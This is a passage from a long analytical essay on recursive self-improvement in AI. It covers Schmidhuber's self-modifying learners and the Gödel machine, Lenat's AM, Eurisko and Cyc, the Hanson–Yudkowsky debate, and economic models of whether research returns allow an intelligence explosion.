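A learner in Schmidhuber's experiments of the 1990s had one long life, during which it acted, received rewards and changed its own code. Its policy consisted of everything about it that could change, including the instructions for altering the policy, so the learner could change how it made changes.

Most random changes to a program do harm, so the learner needed a way to remove bad ones. Schmidhuber used a rule called the success-story algorithm, which compares the average reward per step since each surviving change with the average since the surviving change before it. The first change is compared with the average over the learner's whole life. If the average since the latest change isn't higher, the algorithm undoes that change and checks the one before, until every remaining change passes.

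For example, a learner earns 100 points in its first 1,000 steps and then makes change A. By step 2,000 it has 300 points and makes change B. By step 3,000 it has 450, and the algorithm runs.

| Period | Points earned | Steps | Points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole life | 450 | 3,000 | 0.15 |
| Since A | 350 | 2,000 | 0.175 |
| Since B | 150 | 1,000 | 0.15 |

The algorithm undoes B because the rate since B is lower than the rate since A, and it keeps A because the rate since A is higher than the average over the whole life.

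This method can also keep a change that helps only by leading to later improvements. Suppose change A earns no extra reward itself but alters how the learner chooses its next change, leading to change B, which triples the reward. The reward rate since A then rises too, so both changes survive. Eurisko had no comparable test of whether a new heuristic improved results over the long run.

But the algorithm relies on timing, so it cannot identify what caused an increase. If the environment became easier just after B, both changes would survive even if neither had any effect. The learner lives only once, so it can't repeat the same period without the changes and compare. The policy controlled when the algorithm ran, so it could wait for more evidence, but waiting used up part of the learner's life.

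Schmidhuber reported that these learners solved a complex task by self-modification alone, in an environment they could only partly observe, with far more possible states than most in the literature. This is better evidence than Friedberg's, because the changes led to success on a hard task. But it doesn't show that later improvements came faster than earlier ones, as a k above 1 would require. He also wrote that little work had been done on self-improving machines outside his own laboratories in Switzerland and Munich, so few others had tested how far such methods could go.

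### The Gödel machine

Testing a change by running with it is slow, and in the worst case a single test takes the learner's whole lifetime. Schmidhuber replaced tests with proofs wherever a machine could predict the outcome. He called the design the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown in 1931 how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

1. Its designers write a set of axioms. These describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, the rewards, whatever the designers know about the environment, the rules of probability, and the machine's own initial code. The axioms also define utility, which is typically the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life.

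2. The machine runs an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher side by side. The searcher tries out short programs, called proof techniques, which write proofs and suggest rewrites of the machine's code. They can add only axioms, valid inferences and direct observations of the machine's state, so an invalid step can never enter a proof.

3. The searcher looks for a proof of one particular kind of statement, the target theorem. For a proposed rewrite and a time t₁ in the near future, the theorem is:

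   utility if the machine switches at t₁ > utility if it does not switch at t₁

4. Once it has a proof, the machine checks that t₁ has not already passed. It then waits until t₁ and hands control to the rewrite, which can replace any of the software, including the problem solver, the proof searcher and the axioms.

Some target theorems should be easy to prove. For example, a rewrite that would double the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is clearly worthwhile if switching takes a negligible part of the machine's remaining life. The machine only needs to prove that switching has a higher utility than not switching, without calculating either utility.

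It would be much harder to prove that the chess player from the first section will win more games with a new weight. The tuner can test the weight by playing 200 games, but a Gödel machine would need axioms about its future opponents and a proof that the new weight raises its expected number of wins against them.

#### What the optimality theorem promises

Schmidhuber proved that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite made in this way is "globally optimal", meaning that switching now has a higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find a different rewrite later. The proof is short. If the machine does not switch, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes the benefit of any better rewrite it would find.

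The same reasoning applies to changes to the improver. A rewrite's utility depends on everything the rewritten machine will do, including how it will rewrite itself. A proof that the rewrite is worthwhile therefore covers its effect on later self-improvement, so the machine needs no separate program to improve the improver, another to improve that one, and so on.

The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever change, because it applies only after the machine has found a proof. It also doesn't guarantee that the new program is the best possible, only that it beats whatever the machine's searcher would have found, as measured by its utility function. The axioms also have to be true, because a machine with a false assumption about its environment could correctly prove that a harmful rewrite was a good one.

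Schmidhuber acknowledged that even a machine with unlimited computing power has to ignore some useful changes, because Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A real machine also has to ignore changes that it cannot prove useful in the time and memory available. This did not worry him, because if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, people cannot do much about it either.

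That reply is unconvincing as a comparison with human engineers. Programmers often improve software by trying a change and keeping it if it works, and they rarely prove anything. Schmidhuber could answer that his machine can reason about probabilities, so it needs to prove only that a change raises the expected reward, not that it is certain to help. This standard is less strict, but somebody still has to supply suitable axioms and the machine still has to find the proof.

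#### Why no practical version followed

The search for a proof can be hopelessly long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives shorter proof techniques a larger share of the running time. He proved that the searcher is at most a constant factor slower than the fastest technique for finding the proof, however difficult the proof is. But the constant can be enormous. If the language has ten instructions, a technique that is 20 instructions long gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time. If that technique needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, the whole search takes roughly 10²³ steps, or about three million years at a billion steps per second.

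Schmidhuber expected the machine to reduce such constants by rewriting its own proof searcher, which earlier designs with a fixed searcher could not do. But the machine's slow initial searcher has to find the first rewrite. The designers could help by choosing a language in which the same technique took five instructions instead of 20. The search would then need about 10⁸ steps and finish in a tenth of a second. Lisp gave AM this advantage, and here too people would have to supply it.

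Rewriting the proof searcher also raises a logical problem called the Löbian obstacle. The new searcher will make further changes whenever it proves that they are useful. To show that this is safe in general, the old machine has to prove that whatever the new searcher proves is true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. The machine may still be able to justify particular changes, such as a faster subroutine that gives the same output. The obstacle affects open-ended changes to the improver, which matter most for recursive self-improvement.

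In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Schmidhuber acknowledged that practical Gödel machines did not yet exist and would need a careful choice of axioms and proof searcher. His colleague Bas Steunebrink said in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), that he was still working on an implementation. *Can Machines Design?* (2018) proposes a Gödel machine for design problems but does not implement it, and repeats a warning by the AI researcher Laurent Orseau that the machine would need an extremely large amount of computation for all but simple problems.

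Researchers who wanted a working system dropped the requirement for proof. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) found that practical systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine now rely on statistical estimates or benchmark scores instead. It also concluded that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

Statistical tests can still provide a weaker guarantee. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that accepts a change once it has strong enough evidence that the change helps. The user sets a limit on the chance of ever accepting a change that does not help, and the system divides this allowance among all its tests. With a limit of 5 per cent, it might allow 2.5 per cent for the first test, 1.25 per cent for the second, and so on, halving each time until the tenth test gets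 about 0.005 per cent. Later changes would need much stronger evidence than early ones, so the system would have to run more trials or miss more real improvements. Wu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between wrong changes, missed improvements and the effort of checking.

### What people had fixed

Schmidhuber's two designs left the most open to change, but in every case people chose the starting language and the original standard of success.

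| System | Representation | Improver | Evaluator | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedberg's machine | Fixed: 64 instructions for a simulated computer | Fixed: the Learner's rule for scoring and replacing instructions | Fixed: the Teacher's check of each answer | Fixed: time on an IBM 704 |
| Evolving programs | Fixed: the programming language | Operators could evolve in meta-genetic programming and autoconstructive evolution; the selection rule was fixed | Fixed: test problems, or in Tierra the rules of the world | Fixed: population size and length of run |
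| Self-modifying policies | Fixed: the instructions available to the policy | Open to change, from a starting policy that people wrote | Fixed: the rewards and the rule for undoing changes; the policy could choose when to apply the rule | Fixed: one lifetime of steps |
| Gödel machine (never built in practical form) | People write the first language and axioms; the machine can replace them | People write the first proof searcher; the machine can replace it | People write the first utility function; the machine can change it only if the old one favours the change | People supply the first hardware; the machine can add more if it proves that this pays |

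## The case that human designers were the limit

People chose the first language and the first standard of success for all these systems, but that doesn't prove their choices caused the stalls. The argument that they did combines three separate claims: that a program used up the knowledge its designers had put in, that it needed people to repair and redirect it between runs, and that the designers did not know how to build a good enough starting system.

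Each claim corresponds to at least one of Lenat's four remedies for AM's stall. New heuristics and new editing operations would have added to AM's knowledge, a human expert would have redirected AM, and a new programming vocabulary would have changed its design. Lenat came to consider the expert and the vocabulary the two most powerful remedies. Both depended on people at first, although Eurisko later added some new kinds of slot to its own vocabulary.

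### Knowledge that ran out

AM's starting concepts included the bag, a collection that can hold the same element more than once. Bags suit arithmetic because adding 2 and 2 requires a collection with two 2s. Lenat therefore saw little significance in AM's discovery of arithmetic. He warned that people have already worked out a good representation in an old field, so a program that starts with it will make discovery look easier than it is.

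In Eurisko, general methods achieved little without such help. The program had several, including generate and test, which proposes candidates and checks each one, and hill climbing, which keeps taking whatever step raises the score. Few produced a useful result, and Lenat found it more efficient to write a specific heuristic for each new situation. Eurisko was also supposed to learn about its users, but it learned very little, which did not surprise Lenat because he had given it no deep model of how people behave at a computer.

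Eurisko did far better in the fleet game, for which Lenat had entered 146 concepts by hand. This fits the claim that its success depended on what people had told it. But the two cases also differ in how easily Eurisko could test its ideas. It could test a fleet in a simulated battle lasting 2 to 30 minutes, but it had no comparable way to test a theory about its users.

The idea of "using up" knowledge is also unclear for a program that creates new concepts. Haase pointed out that a fixed vocabulary allows only a limited number of new definitions. If AM combined its 115 starting concepts in ordered pairs, each way of combining them would give 13,225 candidates. A program that could not reuse its results would then have no pairs left to try. If it could add every result to its vocabulary, it would have about 178 million pairs to try in the next round.

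AM could reuse most of its results, so it can't have run out of candidates. It ran out of good heuristics for choosing which ones to try, which was Lenat's first explanation of the stall. This version of the claim that human designers were the limit overlaps with the claim that search was, because a heuristic helps by letting the program skip useless candidates.

### Cyc

Lenat concluded that programs learned slowly because they had so little knowledge. Eurisko had only a tiny fraction of the knowledge of a six-year-old child. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, which Lenat published in 1987, argues that a program needs a great deal of knowledge about the world to perform a complex task well. In an unexpected situation, it also has to fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant field. Lenat thought a program's behaviour would change in kind once its knowledge passed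 certain thresholds.

In 1984 he had started a project, Cyc, to cross them. Cyc is a collection of everyday facts and rules that people entered by hand, such as "every tree is a plant" and "plants eventually die". Lenat planned to continue until Cyc knew enough to read, ask questions and learn the rest for itself. According to *Found*, a post on a retrocomputing forum about his surviving source code, he originally meant Cyc to supply knowledge to Eurisko's discovery engine.

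Cyc comes closest to testing the claim about knowledge. If Eurisko stopped because it lacked everyday knowledge, learning should speed up as Cyc's knowledge base grows. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about the project in a 2008 debate, later published in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson found Lenat's reasoning plausible and summed up the lesson of Eurisko as "architecture is overrated". Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc, because an AI must be able to produce such knowledge itself.

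By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc had a lot of content but still did not learn fast. He suggested that it might need more content, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. When Lenat died in 2023, people had worked on Cyc for almost forty years, and it still could not take over its own education. This is evidence against the idea that adding everyday facts is enough, at least in Cyc's format. It is weaker evidence about heuristics, since a program can contain millions of facts and still have poor rules for choosing what to investigate.

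### Repairs between runs

The best evidence that Eurisko needed supervision is Lenat's estimate that he deserved 60 per cent of the credit for the fleet victories. But by his account, Eurisko produced all the innovative designs and design rules, and identified most of them as important. Lenat recognised the importance of the rest and removed faulty rules, though he thought Eurisko would have corrected those itself after wasting a lot of time.

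Much of his supervision therefore saved computing time, which supports the search explanation as much as this one. But he also helped by recognising a discovery that Eurisko had overlooked and might otherwise never have used.

People also did work that the 60 per cent may not include. Somebody started Eurisko on the fleet game by pointing a cursor at the topic of games. The researchers added three heuristics for running simulated battles, which checked whether a battle was over, predicted the winner and detected endless loops. In number theory, Lenat tidied up concepts that Eurisko had found, for example by replacing a slow method of factoring with a fast one. He expected people to become less like teachers and more like fellow researchers as Eurisko matured, and the later sessions did become less frequent and less like lessons.

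The claim about supervision correctly predicts that the chess program would soon stall after its owners stopped adding points by hand. Once the gains in such a process become steady, the loop supplies a share k of each gain and people supply the rest. If people supply 60 per cent, k is 0.4, and when they leave, each round gains only 40 per cent as much as the one before.

Lenat was dividing the credit for a tournament, not measuring gains per round, so 0.4 is not an estimate of Eurisko's k. But the calculation suggests running two copies of Eurisko from the same starting point, supervising only one, and comparing how quickly their gains shrink. Lenat left Eurisko alone for about 12 hours at a time, but his 1983 account doesn't record how its progress changed during those hours.

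Yudkowsky pointed out that Lenat was still working on Eurisko when it stopped making progress. Lenat had pruned its heuristics and redirected its work, but eventually he could not get it to improve any further. If a lack of supervision had been the whole problem, more supervision should have kept the program going.

### A better starting system

In the debate, Yudkowsky called Eurisko possibly the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. He thought it was in one sense more recursive than people or natural selection, because its rules could edit the rules that did the editing. He was not surprised that it stalled, because it had not started with human-level intelligence, and its changes to itself were either blind, like mutations, or came from simple rules. It lacked what he called insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people cross a search space quickly.

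He used an optimising compiler to show why access to one's own code is not enough. A compiler translates a program into instructions a machine can run, and an optimising compiler also makes the result faster. If it compiles itself, the new version runs faster but has no new methods for speeding up programs, so compiling itself again normally produces the same code.

The exception is a compiler that has too little time to try every optimisation it knows. Yudkowsky supposed that the first pass made it 20 per cent faster. The faster version could then try more optimisations in the same time, bringing the total gain to 24 per cent, then 24.8 per cent, with a limit of 25 per cent. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2. To improve further, the compiler would need somebody to give it new kinds of optimisation or a way of inventing them.

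Yudkowsky's alternative, which he set out in 2001 and 2007, was a seed AI, an initial program that people design to take over its own development. Zhang and colleagues describe a seed AI as getting better at improving itself as well as at particular tasks. People would have to design only the seed, but they would have to get it right. Eurisko could edit much of itself but did not understand enough to do so well.

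The computer scientist Alan Turing had suggested a similar division of labour in 1950. He calculated that about sixty programmers could write an adult mind directly in fifty years, if they never had to throw anything away. He proposed programming a child's mind and educating it instead. He hoped that a child's brain contained so little mechanism that programming it would be easy. Hall estimates that educating the child's mind would take less than 1 per cent of the labour of writing the adult mind.

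Hall wrote that after half a century, researchers were close to producing the equivalent of a mind without the key abilities to learn and grow. Those abilities seemed to require a cleverness that had eluded everyone. On this view, researchers may have failed because they did not know what to build, even if a fairly small program would have been enough.

The best evidence that human designers were the limit comes from specific faults that Lenat did not see when he built AM and Eurisko. He took years to realise that long IF and THEN parts made heuristics almost impossible to edit. Haase later partly rebuilt both programs and found that CANONIZE could not use its own output. CANONIZE would still have had that fault even if AM had run for much longer with a person regularly removing its bad concepts. But by 1987 Haase's repaired version had not advanced far enough to show that a better design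 would keep improving.

Yudkowsky's explanation is also hard to separate from the one about search, because insight helps by reducing the number of candidates a program has to try. The explanations differ over whether the designers could have built a program with insight on the computers of the 1980s if they had known how, or whether a much faster computer could have made up for the lack of insight.

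### Hall's reply to the bootstrap fallacy

Hall asked whether there is a level of ability above which a learning machine can improve itself without limit. He called this universality, by analogy with computers. Once a computer can perform a small set of basic operations, it can compute anything that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A similar threshold for learning would explain why programs below it stalled, and a better program might not stall.

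Universality is different from both human-level intelligence and speed. A person might be able to build a machine that is their equal, and that machine might be able to build its own equal, without either being able to build something better. Hall calculated that, if computers kept improving at their usual rate, the first human-level AI would run a thousand times faster after ten years and could read a book in a second, but it might still be unable to understand anything that the original version couldn't.

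Hall took the arguments against universality seriously. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. People learn quickly as children and then level off, and nobody has seen a person's intelligence grow in a runaway loop. Research on programs that write programs had largely died out by the time he was writing, and genetic programming, the main branch that remained, had reached the same kind of limit as AM and Eurisko.

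On the other side, Hall cited a method of prediction devised by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, which provably finds any regularity in a string of symbols. Computers can only approximate the method, but Hall saw no barrier to better and better approximations. He also thought people must have crossed some mental threshold that Neanderthals had not, because Neanderthal technology hardly changed for 100,000 years although their brains were larger than ours.

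Hall was most convinced by the example of science. A single scientist can get stuck in one way of thinking, as a program with a strong bias can, but others start from different assumptions, and eventually someone finds assumptions that fit. He saw no limit to what such a community could learn. Anyone who could build one human-level AI could build a community of them, so he concluded that unlimited self-improvement was possible.

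He suspected that research scientists reach universality but that the average person falls just short. He argued that scientists need an IQ of about 140 and that about 1 per cent of people become scientists or engineers. He therefore expected that machines would have to reach the level of research scientists, and work in a community, before unlimited feedback could begin. This would make a takeoff slower than many people imagined.

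The example of science weakens the general claim that learning systems must stall. But Hall inferred that science has no limit from the fact that nobody has reached one, and his IQ threshold is speculation. The comparison is also of little help in understanding Eurisko's design. A scientific community has laboratories, libraries, centuries of work and millions of people, and Hall did not identify which of these a program would need to reproduce.

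### Thresholds: what is proved and what is analogy

The idea of a threshold goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s. A machine tool makes things simpler than itself, but living things reproduce and sometimes have more complex descendants. Von Neumann thought there was "a minimum number of parts below which complication is degenerative", so a machine with fewer parts could build only machines simpler than itself. Above that minimum, a machine could build others as complicated as itself or more so, and the process could become explosive. He never defined complication exactly, but described it as "the potentiality to do things".

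His solution was to build from a description. The machine has a constructor, which can build whatever a tape describes, and a copier, which duplicates the tape. The tape describes both parts, so the constructor can read it and build a new machine, and the copier then gives that machine its own tape. Because the copier duplicates the tape, the tape does not have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another description, and so on forever. If someone adds a part to the description, the next machine and its descendants will have that part.

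Von Neumann's result proves that a machine need not be more complicated than what it builds. It does not explain where a better description comes from, which was Eurisko's difficulty. Eurisko could already make new heuristics as complicated as its old ones, but many of them were useless. Hall used the result only as an analogy, suggesting that a mind might contain a universal constructor for concepts.

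Zhang and colleagues developed the analogy further in 2026. They propose that sustained self-improvement in language models requires introspection, which they define as a system's ability to simulate its own operations and use the results to choose how to change itself. Their mathematics starts from a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can obtain its own source code and compute with it. A simple example is a quine, a program that prints its own code. Zhang and colleagues use the same technique to construct a program that simulates itself.

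| Statement | Support |
|---|---|
| An idealised machine can reproduce itself from a stored description | Proof |
| A program can obtain, simulate and modify a complete description of itself | Proof |
| No general procedure can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement | Proof |
| The introspective program is equivalent to a Gödel machine | Proof, for a particular definition of equivalence |
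| Self-improving AI has a threshold like the one for self-reproduction | Analogy |
| Sustained self-improvement requires complete introspection | Hypothesis, with a related proof inside the formal model |
| Present language models are below the threshold | Judgement based on experiments and the models' architecture |

Zhang and colleagues themselves say that Kleene's theorem alone doesn't show that language models are below the threshold. They add that nobody has a single measure of a model's complexity for locating that threshold.

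Eurisko shows why a complete description would not be enough. It had access to its code and had records describing about half of its functions, but its changes to its control code still failed because it could not predict their effects.

The proof that no procedure can recognise every improvement does not explain the stall either, since human programmers improve programs under the same restriction.

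### What would count against the claim

After a program stalls, it is easy to blame its designers for leaving something out. AM was said to lack heuristics about heuristics, Eurisko to lack everyday knowledge, and Cyc to have too little content or the wrong kind. Each diagnosis led to a new system, and Eurisko did achieve more than AM, so the diagnoses were of some use. But a theory explains very little if its supporters can always find another missing part after the event. Dietterich had a similar complaint about Lenat's untested explanations of AM.

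The claims can be tested if their defenders say beforehand what they expect:

- If a program has used up its knowledge, adding more should restart its progress, and a larger addition should keep it going for longer. The claim is in trouble if a much larger knowledge base makes no difference.
- If a program needs supervision, an unsupervised copy should stall well before a supervised one. The claim is wrong if both stall at about the same point.
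- If the starting design is at fault, the same program should stall again on a much faster computer, and a better design should go further on the old one. The claim is wrong if the old design simply keeps improving once it has enough computing power.

The most direct test would be to have a machine do the design work. It would need to be as good at AI research as the people it replaced, be free to change any part of the system, and have plenty of computing power. If its improvements still shrank from round to round, a lack of human-level designers could not explain the stall.

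Defenders of the claim can answer the charge that they can explain anything by pointing to what Yudkowsky's theory rules out. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a summary of one of his posts from the debate, gives flatlining and taking off as the likely outcomes when a process that can improve other processes is turned on itself, and describes steady progress at a human pace as extremely unlikely. Eurisko's stall is what he would expect from a weak system, but a machine that improved itself steadily for many years without people would be evidence against him. Hanson disagreed because he thought useful tools depend on thousands of small insights.

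Yudkowsky's prediction makes sense if k stays constant, because steady progress then requires a k very close to 1. But k may change. A system could become a better researcher while its remaining problems became harder. If the two effects roughly cancelled out, the system could progress steadily for a long time.

A defender could also argue that a machine equal to human researchers would share their limits, so if it stalled, the starting design would still be at fault. But this reply protects the claim by changing what it predicts. If no designer at human level would have been good enough, replacing the people with equally able machines would not restart progress, as the claim originally predicted it would.

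## The case that improvements get harder to find

A machine that took over the designers' work could still slow down if the difficulty of the remaining problems grew faster than its ability. People who expect this think even a well-designed seed AI would soon have only difficult improvements left, so they do not have to claim that Lenat or anyone else left something out.

### Many small improvements

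Hanson bases his version of the argument on how tools improve. In his published debate with Yudkowsky, he imagined a company called UberTool, which finds a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself and plans to take over most industries later. The nearest real example he knew was the engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and by 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

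Hanson doubted that Engelbart had missed a few key insights. He thought that even a trip to the future to see modern software would have made little difference, because a useful tool also depends on thousands of small insights that accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He compared a mind to a city. Nobody expects a planner to discover a deep theory of cities and then design one vastly better than New York, because a city works well only when people get many details right.

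He also cited economic research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small innovations. The rare innovations with wide uses usually need many small ones to support them. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so he expected improvements in it to be spread across many small innovations too.

Hanson's argument is about the size of improvements, not how hard they are to find. If a thousand small insights remain and each is as easy to find as the last, a program that finds them faster will improve faster. Recent progress in AI looks like this. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing needed to train a model to a given performance has fallen about threefold a year, and perhaps sixfold for modern models, largely through many incremental changes. Hanson seems to have been right that improvements are small, but they have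 added up to exponential progress for a decade. His argument makes a sudden leap by one isolated program less likely, but it can explain a stall only if improvements also become harder to find.

Hanson later conceded in *Foom Update* that architecture had substantially influenced the performance of recent AI systems, though perhaps no more than it had in earlier ones. He also wrote that these systems had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement". That description is now out of date, since developers use AI to write code for new AI systems and to run experiments on improving them.

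### Why the easy gains go first

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The fish in the shallows are easy to catch and go first. The rest are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent, so yield growth per research dollar fell by nearly half.

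Thorstad grants that self-improvement could start quickly, but doubts that fast growth would last long enough to take a machine far beyond people, because even a small loss of productivity compounds over many cycles. World population, for example, grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and one model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

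Thorstad made the same point against the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that a 10 per cent gain in a machine's abilities would probably give its successor a gain of more than 10 per cent. Chalmers's evidence was that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person had led to the computer. Thorstad replied that this example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy improvements. He also objected that Chalmers had confused intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

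The AI researcher François Chollet reached a similar conclusion in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In its summary, quoted in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he predicts that self-improving systems will progress in a straight line or along an S-shaped curve because of bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he explained that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part turns another part into the bottleneck. Thorstad points out that if engineers cut nine-tenths of a program's running time to almost nothing but cannot speed up the rest, the program runs at most ten times faster.

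Returns diminish more mildly in chess, where multiplying computing power by a given factor adds a roughly constant amount of playing strength. A blog post by CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, explores what would happen if designing machines followed the same pattern. If a machine improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence grows like T log T, where T is time. Between T = 1,000 and T = 2,000, it rises by a factor of 2.2, compared with 2 for a straight line.

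Lambert gives reasons specific to language models. An AI agent can reduce a single measure, such as a model's error on test data, but this does not always make the model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says that in the later stages of training, over 90 per cent of the challenge is getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He also expects agents to repeat more of one another's work as developers add more agents.

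Lambert quotes a passage on the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The passage's evidence is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak support, because the number of patents depends on law and business practice as well as on how hard inventing is.

### The growth equation

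Economists have a standard equation for diminishing returns to research. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain economic growth, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes how recent writers apply it to AI. Leaving out a constant, it is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × S^λ

A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does on given hardware, and S is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much progress increases with extra effort. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. A lower λ means that researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, which Lambert worries agents will do.

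The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as A rises. If β is 0, a fixed effort raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it raises A by the same amount every year, so the percentage shrinks. If β is above 1, the amount shrinks too.

The returns to research, r, are λ/β. When λ is 1 and A is well above its starting level, r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* instead uses r for 1 + λ − β, but both quantities pass 1 where λ equals β.

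If people do the research, S depends on how many of them the field can hire. If AI does it on a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research, so S rises in step with A. (This counts only labour and leaves out the computing power that experiments use.) With S = A, the equation becomes dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year:

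| β | r | Months taken by each of the first five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 |

With β = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and A would become infinite after about 41 months, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. With β = 2, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so ten doublings take 1,023 years.

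Progress becomes harder in all three rows, so evidence that ideas are getting harder to find does not by itself rule out an explosion. An explosion is ruled out only if the difficulty rises faster than AI adds research effort. Even then, growth continues. In the last row, A rises by the same amount every year, which is the roughly linear progress that Lambert expects. The gains in the first four years are 1, 0.58, 0.42 and 0.32 doublings. The loop strength k stays below 1 but rises towards it, so the total gain has no limit, unlike that of a chess program whose k stays at 0.5.

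### How fast research gets harder

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treated growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and found productivity falling everywhere they looked, across various industries, products and firms. Computer chips kept doubling in density about every two years, but by 2014 a doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) put the fall in chip researchers' productivity at about 6.8 per cent a year, which halves it every ten years.

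These figures come from the best-known example of falling research productivity, yet the growth equation implies an explosion if the product could do its own research. Between 1971 and 2014, density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times. When growth is steady, r is the ratio of these two numbers, or about 5. If AI software had the same r, λ was 1 and AI supplied the effort, each doubling would take about 0.57 times as long as the last.

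Chips cannot do that, and their past r may not last, because an industry can have high returns for forty years and then reach a physical limit. Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and that new factories cost billions of dollars.

#### The choice of scale

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the history of chips to argue for an intelligence explosion. He assumed that recalcitrance, the effort needed for a unit gain in intelligence, falls in inverse proportion to a machine's intelligence. In his model, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He based the inverse relationship on the assumption that constant effort had doubled capacity every 18 months, roughly the rate at which chips and software had improved. Thorstad objected that the effort had risen 18-fold, so recalcitrance had increased.

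Thorstad is right that the effort rose, but his conclusion depends on measuring progress in doublings. By the end of the period, each doubling took 18 times as much effort as at the start. But 21 doublings made chips about two million times as dense, so the effort per unit of added density fell more than 100,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* raises a similar objection to Bloom and colleagues. It calls it odd to treat constant exponential growth as normal and to be surprised that doubling an already enormous number takes more people.

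Thorstad's second argument supports his conclusion better. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance. If each doubling of hardware adds one unit of intelligence, the effort needed to add a unit has indeed risen 18-fold.

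But whether a gain counts as linear also depends on the scale. A 400-point lead in chess ratings corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so when a player's rating rises steadily, the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so claims that it must grow slowly or must explode partly reflect the choice of scale.

#### Estimates for AI software

Software efficiency has a natural unit, the amount of computing needed for a given result, so its r is easier to define. In Genewein and colleagues' figures, A grows by a factor of three to six a year. To find r, we also need the growth in research effort over the same period. Analysts could measure effort by the number of researchers, their pay or the computing they use, and these may grow at very different rates. The table gives r for three possible rates.

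| Yearly growth in effort | r if efficiency triples each year | r if efficiency rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 times | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 8 times | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing used for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. If research effort grew equally fast, r would be between 0.8 and 1.3, which is compatible with either a slowdown or an explosion. Training compute is not the same as research effort, so this only illustrates how much the estimate of r depends on what analysts count as effort.

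### Gain, hardness and delay

The growth equation assumes that better software does more research immediately. In practice, developers first have to test an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* separates four quantities that the equation runs together:

- Recursive gain, a, is the percentage by which research becomes more productive when AI's research capability rises by 1 per cent, if nothing gets in the way.
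- Operational closure, χ, is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and the other stages of development.
- Frontier hardness, σ, is the percentage by which further progress gets harder after the same 1 per cent rise.
- Delay, τ, is the time before the improvement returns as faster research.

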